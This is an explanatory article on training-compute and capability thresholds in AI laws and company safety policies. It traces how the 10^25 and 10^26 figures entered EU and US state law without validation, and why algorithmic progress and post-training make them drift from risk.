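# Unvalidated technical thresholds in AI law and developer safety policies

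## What a technical threshold is and what it would take to validate one

A technical threshold is a value of a measurable quantity, such as the computation used to build an AI model or the model's score on a test, above which extra duties apply. These duties range from telling a regulator that the model exists to keeping it off the market. Thresholds appear in AI laws and in the safety policies in which AI companies state which model abilities call for which precautions. Legislators and companies adopted several thresholds before anyone had shown that they correspond to risk, and a few have stayed in force after their proposers or outside experts called them outdated.

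*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The rule compares a quantity with a fixed value, and entities above the value come under more scrutiny than those below it. Such rules are old and appear in nearly every field of regulation. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened supervision from the Federal Reserve, and American law caps the lead in any accessible part of a young child's toy at 100 parts per million. A threshold becomes a *trigger* once a law or policy ties it to a specific consequence. The European Union's AI Act makes 10^25 a trigger by requiring a developer whose model passes it to notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks.

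The quantity AI laws use most often is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numerical values until they fit a large body of data. Engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these processors a week.

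Company policies rely more on tests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone rank models by score. A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can carry out a particular dangerous or economically important task. In one such evaluation, an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network in a controlled environment.

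None of these quantities is itself a risk. Each is a *proxy*, something people measure because they cannot measure the thing they care about.

### Why rules rely on proxies

AI thresholds are meant to prevent large, rare harms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A road-safety agency can use crash records to work out which speeds are deadly, but an AI regulator has no comparable record of disasters, and waiting for one to accumulate would defeat the purpose of the rule.

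The choice of metric also depends on when each one can be known. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that some AI harms may be irreversible once a model is released. A preventive rule therefore needs an indicator that regulators can read before release and that developers cannot easily game. Bommasani and colleagues call the moment when a quantity becomes knowable its determination time. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, because they have to budget for the hardware. Test results exist only after training, and user numbers only after release, so a rule cannot sensibly use either to trigger precautions during training.

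The quantities that are available early tend to be only indirectly related to harm. Heim and Koessler describe how more training compute correlates with lower *loss* (the error a model makes when it predicts its data), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. All three correlations are imperfect. Researchers have found tasks on which models got worse as they grew, at least for a while, and abilities can seem to appear in jumps while loss improves smoothly. The correlation between capability and risk is the weakest, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and on how well hospitals, banks and governments can withstand the attempt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a more indirect one.

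Using capability alone has drawbacks. Capability tests come late and cost more than measuring compute, and a developer might manage to lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less able. Compute is harder to game this way because, for a given method, using less of it produces a weaker model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that crude proxies are also easier to apply and explain, and that companies can predict where they will stand.

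Heim and Koessler conclude from this trade-off that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. They would use compute as an easy first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use capability tests and risk assessments to decide which safeguards a model needs. They cite a precedent from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a full assessment of the ecological risk only if it does.

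### The two errors

Most risks increase gradually, so a threshold with a sharp cutoff will misclassify some models. A false positive is a harmless model above the threshold, which creates unnecessary work for its developer and the regulator. A false negative is a dangerous model below the threshold, which does not get the scrutiny it needs.

Suppose that developers release 100 models in a year and that 3 of them could do serious damage. A low threshold covers 20 models, including all 3 dangerous ones, so 17 of the assessments are needless. A higher threshold covers 5 models, 2 of them dangerous, which cuts the needless assessments to 3 but misses one dangerous model. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and only a better measure can reduce both. In practice, nobody has a list of the dangerous models, which is why the choice of threshold has rested so heavily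 on judgement.

How many false positives and false negatives to accept is partly a question of values. A threshold well below the most capable current models (the *frontier models*) provides a margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models turn out to be benign, while a threshold above the frontier burdens almost no one but may miss risky models that already exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that small firms might drop a product if they cannot afford the required audit, so a false positive can do more harm than adding paperwork.

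Some false negatives come from the kind of quantity chosen, and changing the threshold's value can't fix them without creating many false positives. Specialised biological models, such as those that predict protein structure, need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, according to Heim and Koessler. A compute threshold designed for chatbots would miss them all, and a threshold low enough to include them would also include many ordinary models.

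Other parts of a rule can make up for some of a threshold's errors. Erben and colleagues note that the EU's compute threshold does not have to be perfect, because the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving regulators enough technical knowledge to grant exemptions quickly, but concedes that some imprecision is unavoidable.

### What validation would require

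*Validation* means showing, with evidence, that a measure separates risky cases from harmless ones well enough for its use. A rough threshold can be enough to require a company to send a notification, but one that decides whether a model may be released needs much stronger support. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* rules out using compute for release decisions.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies three assumptions behind the EU's compute threshold: that developers can measure or report compute reliably, that the value separates high-risk from lower-risk systems, and that it will continue to do so as the field advances. He considers all three problematic. A validator would have to check each of them, but someone would first have to state the risk, because nobody can test whether a measure tracks an unstated risk.

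The risk a threshold is meant to address often goes unstated. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences that starts with a loose background concept, defines it precisely as a systematised concept, builds an instrument to measure it, and then takes the measurements. They argue that AI practitioners tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. For example, "dangerous cyber capability" becomes a score on a hacking test before anyone has written down what the danger is, who it threatens, or how great it is.

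One way of writing it down is as expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, who find that companies have set their capability thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, propose the formula

E[H] = N × P × h

for each route to harm, where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success. The harm attributable to AI is this figure with AI minus the same figure without it, added up over all routes. The formula forces choices into the open. For cybercrime, the estimate they take as a baseline is about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A threshold calibrated to reported losses would start from a base some thirty times smaller. Anterola and colleagues describe their own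 parameter values as illustrative priors, so the cyber result is a demonstration of method. For biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

A validated measure must also be repeatable, meaning that two competent people who measure the same model should get nearly the same answer. Compute is fairly repeatable. Erben and colleagues compared estimates based on hardware use with estimates based on the size of the model and its training data, and found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when regulators set thresholds in powers of ten. It is harder to agree on what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial training run, whereas a recital of the AI Act also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. No standard method settles such questions across different model designs.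 Ansari adds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report. Company capability tests are less repeatable than compute estimates, since many are proprietary and outsiders cannot repeat them.

The most important evidence for validating a threshold, and the hardest to get, is evidence that it separates more harmful models from less harmful ones. Psychologists, who often measure things they cannot observe directly, ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the relevant kinds of evidence. Content validity concerns whether a test covers the whole of the thing or only the easily measured part. Criterion validity concerns whether scores agree with some external standard, and its predictive form concerns whether they forecast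 what happens in real use. Predictive validity would be the most desirable for a threshold, because it would mean that models above the line do or enable more harm in the world than models below it.

Validation is difficult because there is no external standard to check against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews tests for properties such as situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. It leaves criterion validity out of its framework because no established gold-standard measure of these properties exists. Erben and colleagues say that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". Their evidence on the earlier links is also mixed. Compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task, though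 the risk may depend on just one, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software.

Thresholds therefore cannot be fully validated against real catastrophes, but they can be partly validated. Researchers can run randomised trials in which some participants attempt a task with an AI system and others without it, which gives direct evidence of how much the system raises the chance of success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcome measures that are easy to score but miss the capability in question. Companies can also let outsiders check the reasoning that links a capability to a harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25 per cent for third-party validation of its risk models, because an internal group approves those models and outside experts are at most consulted.

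The evidence for a threshold goes out of date. Algorithms improve, so the same capability takes less compute, and society may get better at defending itself, so the same capability does less damage. A study that validated a threshold is therefore weak evidence for it a few years later unless someone repeats the study. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policymakers need to be able to change the metric as well as the threshold value.

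### How a provisional number goes wrong

The failure that concerns AI thresholds has four steps, the first of which is a *provisional measure*. Somebody needs a number but the ideal quantity is unavailable, so an expert or official proposes a stand-in, usually with caveats. Erben and colleagues suppose that the EU's 10^25 threshold was probably meant to capture models that matched the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. That is a sensible way to pick a starting value, but it doesn't provide evidence about where danger begins.

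The next step is *codification*, when legislators write the measure into a statute or a company writes it into its published policy. The statute or policy rarely includes the caveats that came with the number. Before codification, an analyst who doubts the figure can use another one, but afterwards a developer has to comply with it and plans its products and budgets accordingly.

*Drift* occurs as the technology changes while the threshold stays fixed. This widens the gap between what the threshold covers and the risk it was meant to cover, leading to more false positives or more false negatives. It would happen even if the original value had been perfectly chosen.

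Drift does lasting damage only through *persistence*, meaning that the value stays in force after informed people have recognised the gap. This may happen because nobody has the legal power to change the value, or because those with the power lack the evidence, staff or motive to do so.

Every threshold in the examples above is imperfect, including the limits on lead and the size of banks, but a crude number can be good policy for years if it carries light duties and has a working procedure for revision. A threshold fails when it binds before anyone has validated it and nobody corrects it afterwards. A rule adopted on thin evidence can improve if its makers keep checking it, and a rule that nobody revisits may do little harm if its foundations were sound and its subject changes slowly, but neither set of conditions holds for AI.

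Correcting a threshold also depends on stating the risk, the step rule-makers most often skip. Erben and colleagues ask whether the EU's threshold exists to give regulators an early look at the newest and largest models, or to cover every model at a given level of capability. If the aim is an early look, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow, but if it is to cover a fixed level of capability, the threshold should fall as algorithms become more efficient.

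## How the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds entered law

### An interim figure in an executive order

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy as a stopgap. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect regular reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, state who held the model weights (the numerical values learned in training, which are in effect the model) and explain how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

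The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary to consult other departments, define the technical conditions for coverage, and update them regularly. The duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations only "until such technical conditions are defined". The same section also used 10^26 as a temporary test for American cloud companies that rent computers to foreign customers. The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. It also set an interim threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

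The Commerce Department began collecting information through a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau revised one interim condition, for large computing clusters, by raising the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and no longer requiring the machines to sit in one building. It kept the 10^26 threshold and invited comments on it. The bureau said it would cover biological models in "a separate survey", so the proposed rule had no 10^23 threshold.

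The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a later order, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions under it that conflicted with the new policy. The biological figure lapsed with the rest of the order. No Secretary of Commerce issued a definitive number, and the closest any came was to repeat the interim one.

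Federal officials have since turned to a different measure. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in 2026, calls for a classified benchmarking process that identifies "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Companies take part voluntarily. By the time Trump signed the order, state legislators had already put 10^26 into their own statutes.

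### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, at the end of August 2024, ten months after Biden's order. The bill covered any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on additional data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

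SB 1047 attached much heavier consequences to 10^26 than the executive order had. Under the order, developers that crossed the threshold had to send information to the government, and Commerce estimated that its proposed rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. SB 1047 would have required developers to build the means to shut the model down completely, write a safety protocol before training began, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or similar harm.

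Like the executive order, SB 1047 treated its compute threshold as partly provisional. A state agency would have set the number by regulation from 2027, with 10^26 operations applying until it did. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The bill's successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the law keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the $100 million cost test with a test of company size. Any company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" with basic disclosure duties. Heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

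The drafters of SB 53 also changed what the threshold measures. Commerce had proposed to ask about each training run, and SB 1047 had separate thresholds for original training and fine-tuning. Under SB 53, the developer adds up the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A developer might use 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. On the most natural reading of SB 1047, neither amount exceeds a threshold. Under SB 53, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Commerce had also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. This choice can change the total by up to a factor of two, but SB 53's definition has no such counting rule.

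SB 1047 applied to any AI model above its thresholds, but SB 53 applies only to a *foundation model*, a model trained on a broad data set and designed for general use. A specialised model of protein structure therefore falls outside SB 53 however much compute was used to train it. Neither bill included the 10^23 threshold for biological models.

### New York replaces its own definition

New York legislators gave up their own definition of a frontier model in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match California's. The legislature passed the original version in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), that version covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered models derived from a frontier model by *knowledge distillation*,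 which means training a new model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". A legislator introduced the amendments on 6 January, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

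The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article. Its definition of a frontier model is almost word for word California's, as is its $500 million revenue test, which replaced a test of how much a company had spent on compute. The definition of catastrophic risk also came from California, and the legislators copied the closing sentence of SB 53's findings, changing a "but" to an "and".

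Dropping the cost floor widened the law's coverage, while dropping the distillation rule narrowed it. The cost floor would have excluded more and more models as compute became cheaper, because 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than $100 million. Without it, the basic duties apply to anyone who crosses the compute threshold. The distillation rule would have covered small models that inherit their abilities from a large one, which is a known way for a capable model to stay under a compute threshold. New York now has no rule for those models. Hochul's stated concern was specificity, which might justify rewriting a vague distillation clause but doesn't show that distilled models are safe.

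The legislature reduced the act's requirements and penalties at the same time. The original act barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required an annual independent audit. The amended act has neither provision, and it lowers the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

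### Why drafters reused the number

Biden's order set its threshold at "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended New York law use the same wording. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* quotes the New York text. SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster also repeats the order's capacity of 10^20 operations a second and its network speed of 100 gigabits a second.

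The 10^26 threshold was chosen partly because it was high. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Legislators who adopted it could promise to leave nearly every existing product and every small company alone. California's legislators included that aim in SB 53's findings, which describe alerting the public to risks from the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

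The number was also available, and compute suited legislative drafting. When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, it must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, listen to stakeholders, and prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on most of these criteria. The list does not include whether the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones, though the department must also keep the definitions in line with the scientific literature.

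The other reason was consistency, which became a stronger argument each time a legislature adopted the number. A developer that sells in several states would rather count its computing operations once, and Cooley concludes that companies can now plan for California and New York together. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the law as modelled on the California and New York laws.

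Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier model as one above 10^26 operations *or* above $100 million in compute cost, whereas SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required both. The Illinois definition therefore also covers models above 10^26 operations that cost less than $100 million, and models that cost more than $100 million but stay below 10^26 operations. No evidence about risk favoured either version.

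The 10^26 threshold reappeared at the federal level in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules and suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's frontier-model provisions closely follow the state laws, including the threshold, but that even its basic duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. It keeps the compute threshold and ranks developers by revenue and spending on AI, with the top tier starting at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years.

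The states took the 10^26 threshold from a federal order, and drafters of federal legislation then followed the states. Under SB 53, California's reviewers are to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes, so a federal statute that used the threshold would give California a reason to keep it. At each step the drafters could point to wider agreement, but that agreement is not independent evidence for the value, because the legislators copied one another.

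### The EU's lower line

The European Union settled on its threshold within weeks of Biden's order, when negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. The law entered into force in August 2024. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, and a model with such capabilities is classed as posing systemic risk.

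When the Commission explained the agreement in December 2023, it named OpenAI's GPT-4, and probably Google's Gemini, as the models above the European threshold. The American threshold covered almost no models at that time. GPT-4 was therefore high-risk under the European test and unregulated under the American one, although both sets of officials were trying to identify the models most likely to cause serious harm. The tenfold gap makes more sense if the thresholds had different purposes, with the European one placing duties on the best existing models immediately and the American one giving the government notice of the next generation.

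The American laws also define a frontier model by whether it crosses the compute threshold, while the AI Act's definition is based on capability, and crossing its threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets that definition. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and that a developer may rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than those.

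### The triggers in late 2026

By October 2026 the EU and three American states had enacted compute triggers, but only those of the EU and California already applied.

| Jurisdiction | Training compute | Added revenue test | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | Presumption of systemic risk: notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks | In force |
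| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for heavier duties | All: transparency report for each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for heavier duties | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file ownership statements and pay a fee | 1 January 2027 |
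| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for heavier duties | Similar to New York, plus annual independent audits for large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Illinois requires the kind of audit that New York dropped, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this requirement as the first in the country. The Illinois law takes effect in stages, with audits beginning in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

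### Whether the numbers had a technical basis

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, argues that "there is no strong technical basis" for these definitions. Its main evidence about their origin is that the Biden administration chose 10^26 when no model on the market had crossed it. The center says the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Because no models above 10^26 existed in 2023, no one could have observed then that they were more dangerous than those below it.

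The legal texts support the charge that the thresholds were not validated, at least for the United States. The executive order set 10^26 as a temporary number, and the Secretary never replaced it. California's SB 53 opens with sixteen findings, none of which explains why its threshold is 10^26. The case against the EU's 10^25 threshold is a little weaker, because that number corresponded to the compute used to train the leading models of 2023, though not to danger itself.

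Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a coarse filter for the largest developers needs no such proof. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds this position across the literature he reviews, which holds that thresholds remain useful as a "pre-screen" but cannot regulate models on their own. SB 53's findings are consistent with this view, since the legislators concede that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further laws may then be necessary. A coarse filter can also support most of the duties in force. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

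Defending the compute threshold as a filter works for a reporting duty, where wrongly including a model means some extra paperwork for a well-funded company. The defense would have been weaker for SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act because both tied a bar on release to the same threshold, although developers would still have had to assess each model's risk before the bar applied. It also doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10^26 instead of 10^25, a choice that decided whether GPT-4 was covered.

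The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not enacted, comes closest to requiring the missing evidence. It would have a Commerce official set each threshold at the level that best includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, which is a legal version of the test for validation. The official could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

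## How a fixed compute threshold stops tracking risk

A fixed compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations in a statute, covers a changing set of models. Developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute, so models with that capability fall below the threshold. At the same time, they spend more compute on each new generation, so the number of models above the threshold keeps growing.

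### The same capability for less compute

Better data, model designs and training methods let developers get more capability out of each operation. If these improvements make training g times more efficient every year, a capability that once needed T operations needs

T / g^t

operations after t years. Take T = 10^26. At g = 3 the requirement after three years is 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. At g = 6 it is 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. President Biden's order introduced the American figure in October 2023, so by October 2026 it has had three years to age.

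| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the capability needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

If training efficiency triples each year, then after three years a developer can use just under 10^26 operations to train a model that would have needed about 2.7 × 10^27 at the start. The law treats this model the same as a much weaker one trained with just under 10^26 operations three years earlier.

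Nobody knows g with much precision. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval from five to fourteen months. That is a yearly gain of about 2.8, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.3, so a gain of 6 is slightly above this range. The uncertainty compounds, so after three years a capability that once took 10^26 operations would need about 1.7 × 10^25 at the slow end and 6.8 × 10^23 at the fast end, a 25-fold difference. The EU's threshold lies between these two figures, far above the lower one.

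The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which is only loosely connected to whether they can help someone attack a power grid. Measuring efficiency at the frontier would mean training very large models repeatedly with one improvement removed each time. Erben and colleagues call the cost prohibitive and ask whether regulators could pay for such experiments themselves. They add that breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly, but the formula treats g as constant. A regulator can use the formula to estimate roughly how quickly a threshold becomes outdated, but not to predict the month in which the compute needed for a particular capability will drop below the threshold.

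### More models above the line

Training compute appears to have grown faster than efficiency. The training compute of notable AI models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues, as developers bought more and better chips and ran them for longer. Developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to reduce compute. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year.

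Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 operations, and "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. The compute needed to qualify as frontier rises as training compute grows, but the large-scale threshold is fixed and now covers many models that nobody would consider advanced.

The number of models above the EU's threshold has also grown. In December 2023 the Commission could name one model above 10^25, GPT-4, and probably a second. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. That count is an estimate, because many developers do not publish their training compute. To find candidates, Epoch looked for models whose test scores matched the weakest of three models known to exceed 10^25. For Chinese developers, it looked for models that outscored others known to fall just short of 10^25. It then estimated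 each candidate's compute. This search could miss a model trained with a lot of compute that scored poorly, and Epoch's database includes only publicly known models.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models above 10^26 will roughly double every year, from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed the European threshold on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 models to 2,007. A range that wide is little help to an agency deciding how many evaluators to hire. Epoch's mid-2025 count suggests that the low end was closer, at least at first.

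Because of these two trends, a fixed threshold stops tracking both the largest training runs and the level of capability it originally covered. Suppose that each year training runs grow fourfold and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds. After three years, a regulator who started with a threshold of 10^26 would need to raise it to 6.4 × 10^27 to keep watching only the largest runs, or lower it to 3.7 × 10^24 to keep covering the original level of capability. These two values differ by a factor of about 1,700.

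### Why training compute predicts capability less well than it did

Changes in how developers build models have also weakened the link between compute and capability at any given moment. For years, most of the gains came from pre-training, and the later stages used so little compute that the pre-training figure was close to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta spent about 3.5 × 10^23 operations on supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples of good answers) for its Llama 3 405B model. Pre-training took about 3.8 × 10^25, roughly a hundred times as much.

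Then developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason step by step. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, which brought a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning. Erben and colleagues admit that a year earlier they would not have expected post-training to use so much compute. They also warn against generalising from one case, since no other leading company had published comparable details.

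Reinforcement learning may give a model new abilities while adding little compute relative to thresholds set in powers of ten. If pre-training takes 8 × 10^24 operations and reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^24, the total rises by a quarter and only just reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Researchers can raise scores on a single task with even less compute. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters, or weights, to get 80 per cent right. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent by training it on well-chosen synthetic examples, which took only about 2 per cent of its original training compute. Small models like this one still seem unable to reason across many subjects, so a large training run remains a fair sign of broad competence.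 But regulators often worry about a particular skill, and a small training run is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

The clearest case at the frontier is OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI has estimated that the model, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI has published neither figure, and Epoch did not expect the next generation to repeat the pattern. The case shows that a developer can improve its best model without a larger training run, though one reversal doesn't break a trend that held over many years.

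The total doesn't include compute used at answering time. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or produce many answers and pick the best, and both methods make it more capable without further training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass takes only 10^24 when the developer uses repeated sampling and longer reasoning. He reports no experiment behind those figures, so they show the possible size of the effect and are not measurements. He finds that the compute thresholds of the EU and the US order, and the UK's emerging code of practice, attach no obligation to compute used at answering time. Erben and colleagues consider that compute outside the scope of a rule for developers, since the companies that deploy a model usually decide how much of it to use. That is a reasonable way to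 divide responsibility, but it means that a model's legal classification depends on a number the developer fixed before anyone decided how much compute the model would use to answer.

Distillation and synthetic data further weaken the connection between training compute and risk, because they let one model benefit from compute spent on another. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^26 operations and uses its outputs to train a student with 5 × 10^24. The student may inherit much of the teacher's ability, yet its own training total is a hundredth of the teacher's. Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos list other ways to stay under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components from earlier models, expanding a trained model, and using a lot of compute when the model answers.

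### What counts as "cumulative" compute

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend as much on the rules for counting compute as on what the developer did. The AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, but its recital 111 does not specify how to treat most of the techniques that developers now use. Erben and colleagues suggest counting rules to the Commission, separate from the guidelines it published in 2025.

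For ordinary pre-training, they recommend a simple estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters active at each step and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass used to correct the parameters takes about four, for a total of about six. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6 per cent below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

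For everything else, they would start by including all compute that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. In doubtful cases, a developer would count a computation if it changes the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its search for good moves took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move, while training on each move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would have left out more than 99 per cent of the computation. The proposed test counts the search because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the version of the program that generated them.

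Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a single system that sends each question to the most suitable model. Adding up their compute gives 10^26, the American threshold, while counting only the largest model gives 10^25, the European one. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model because they think the combination mostly draws on abilities the models already had. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, but they saw no evidence of this and would reconsider if it happened.

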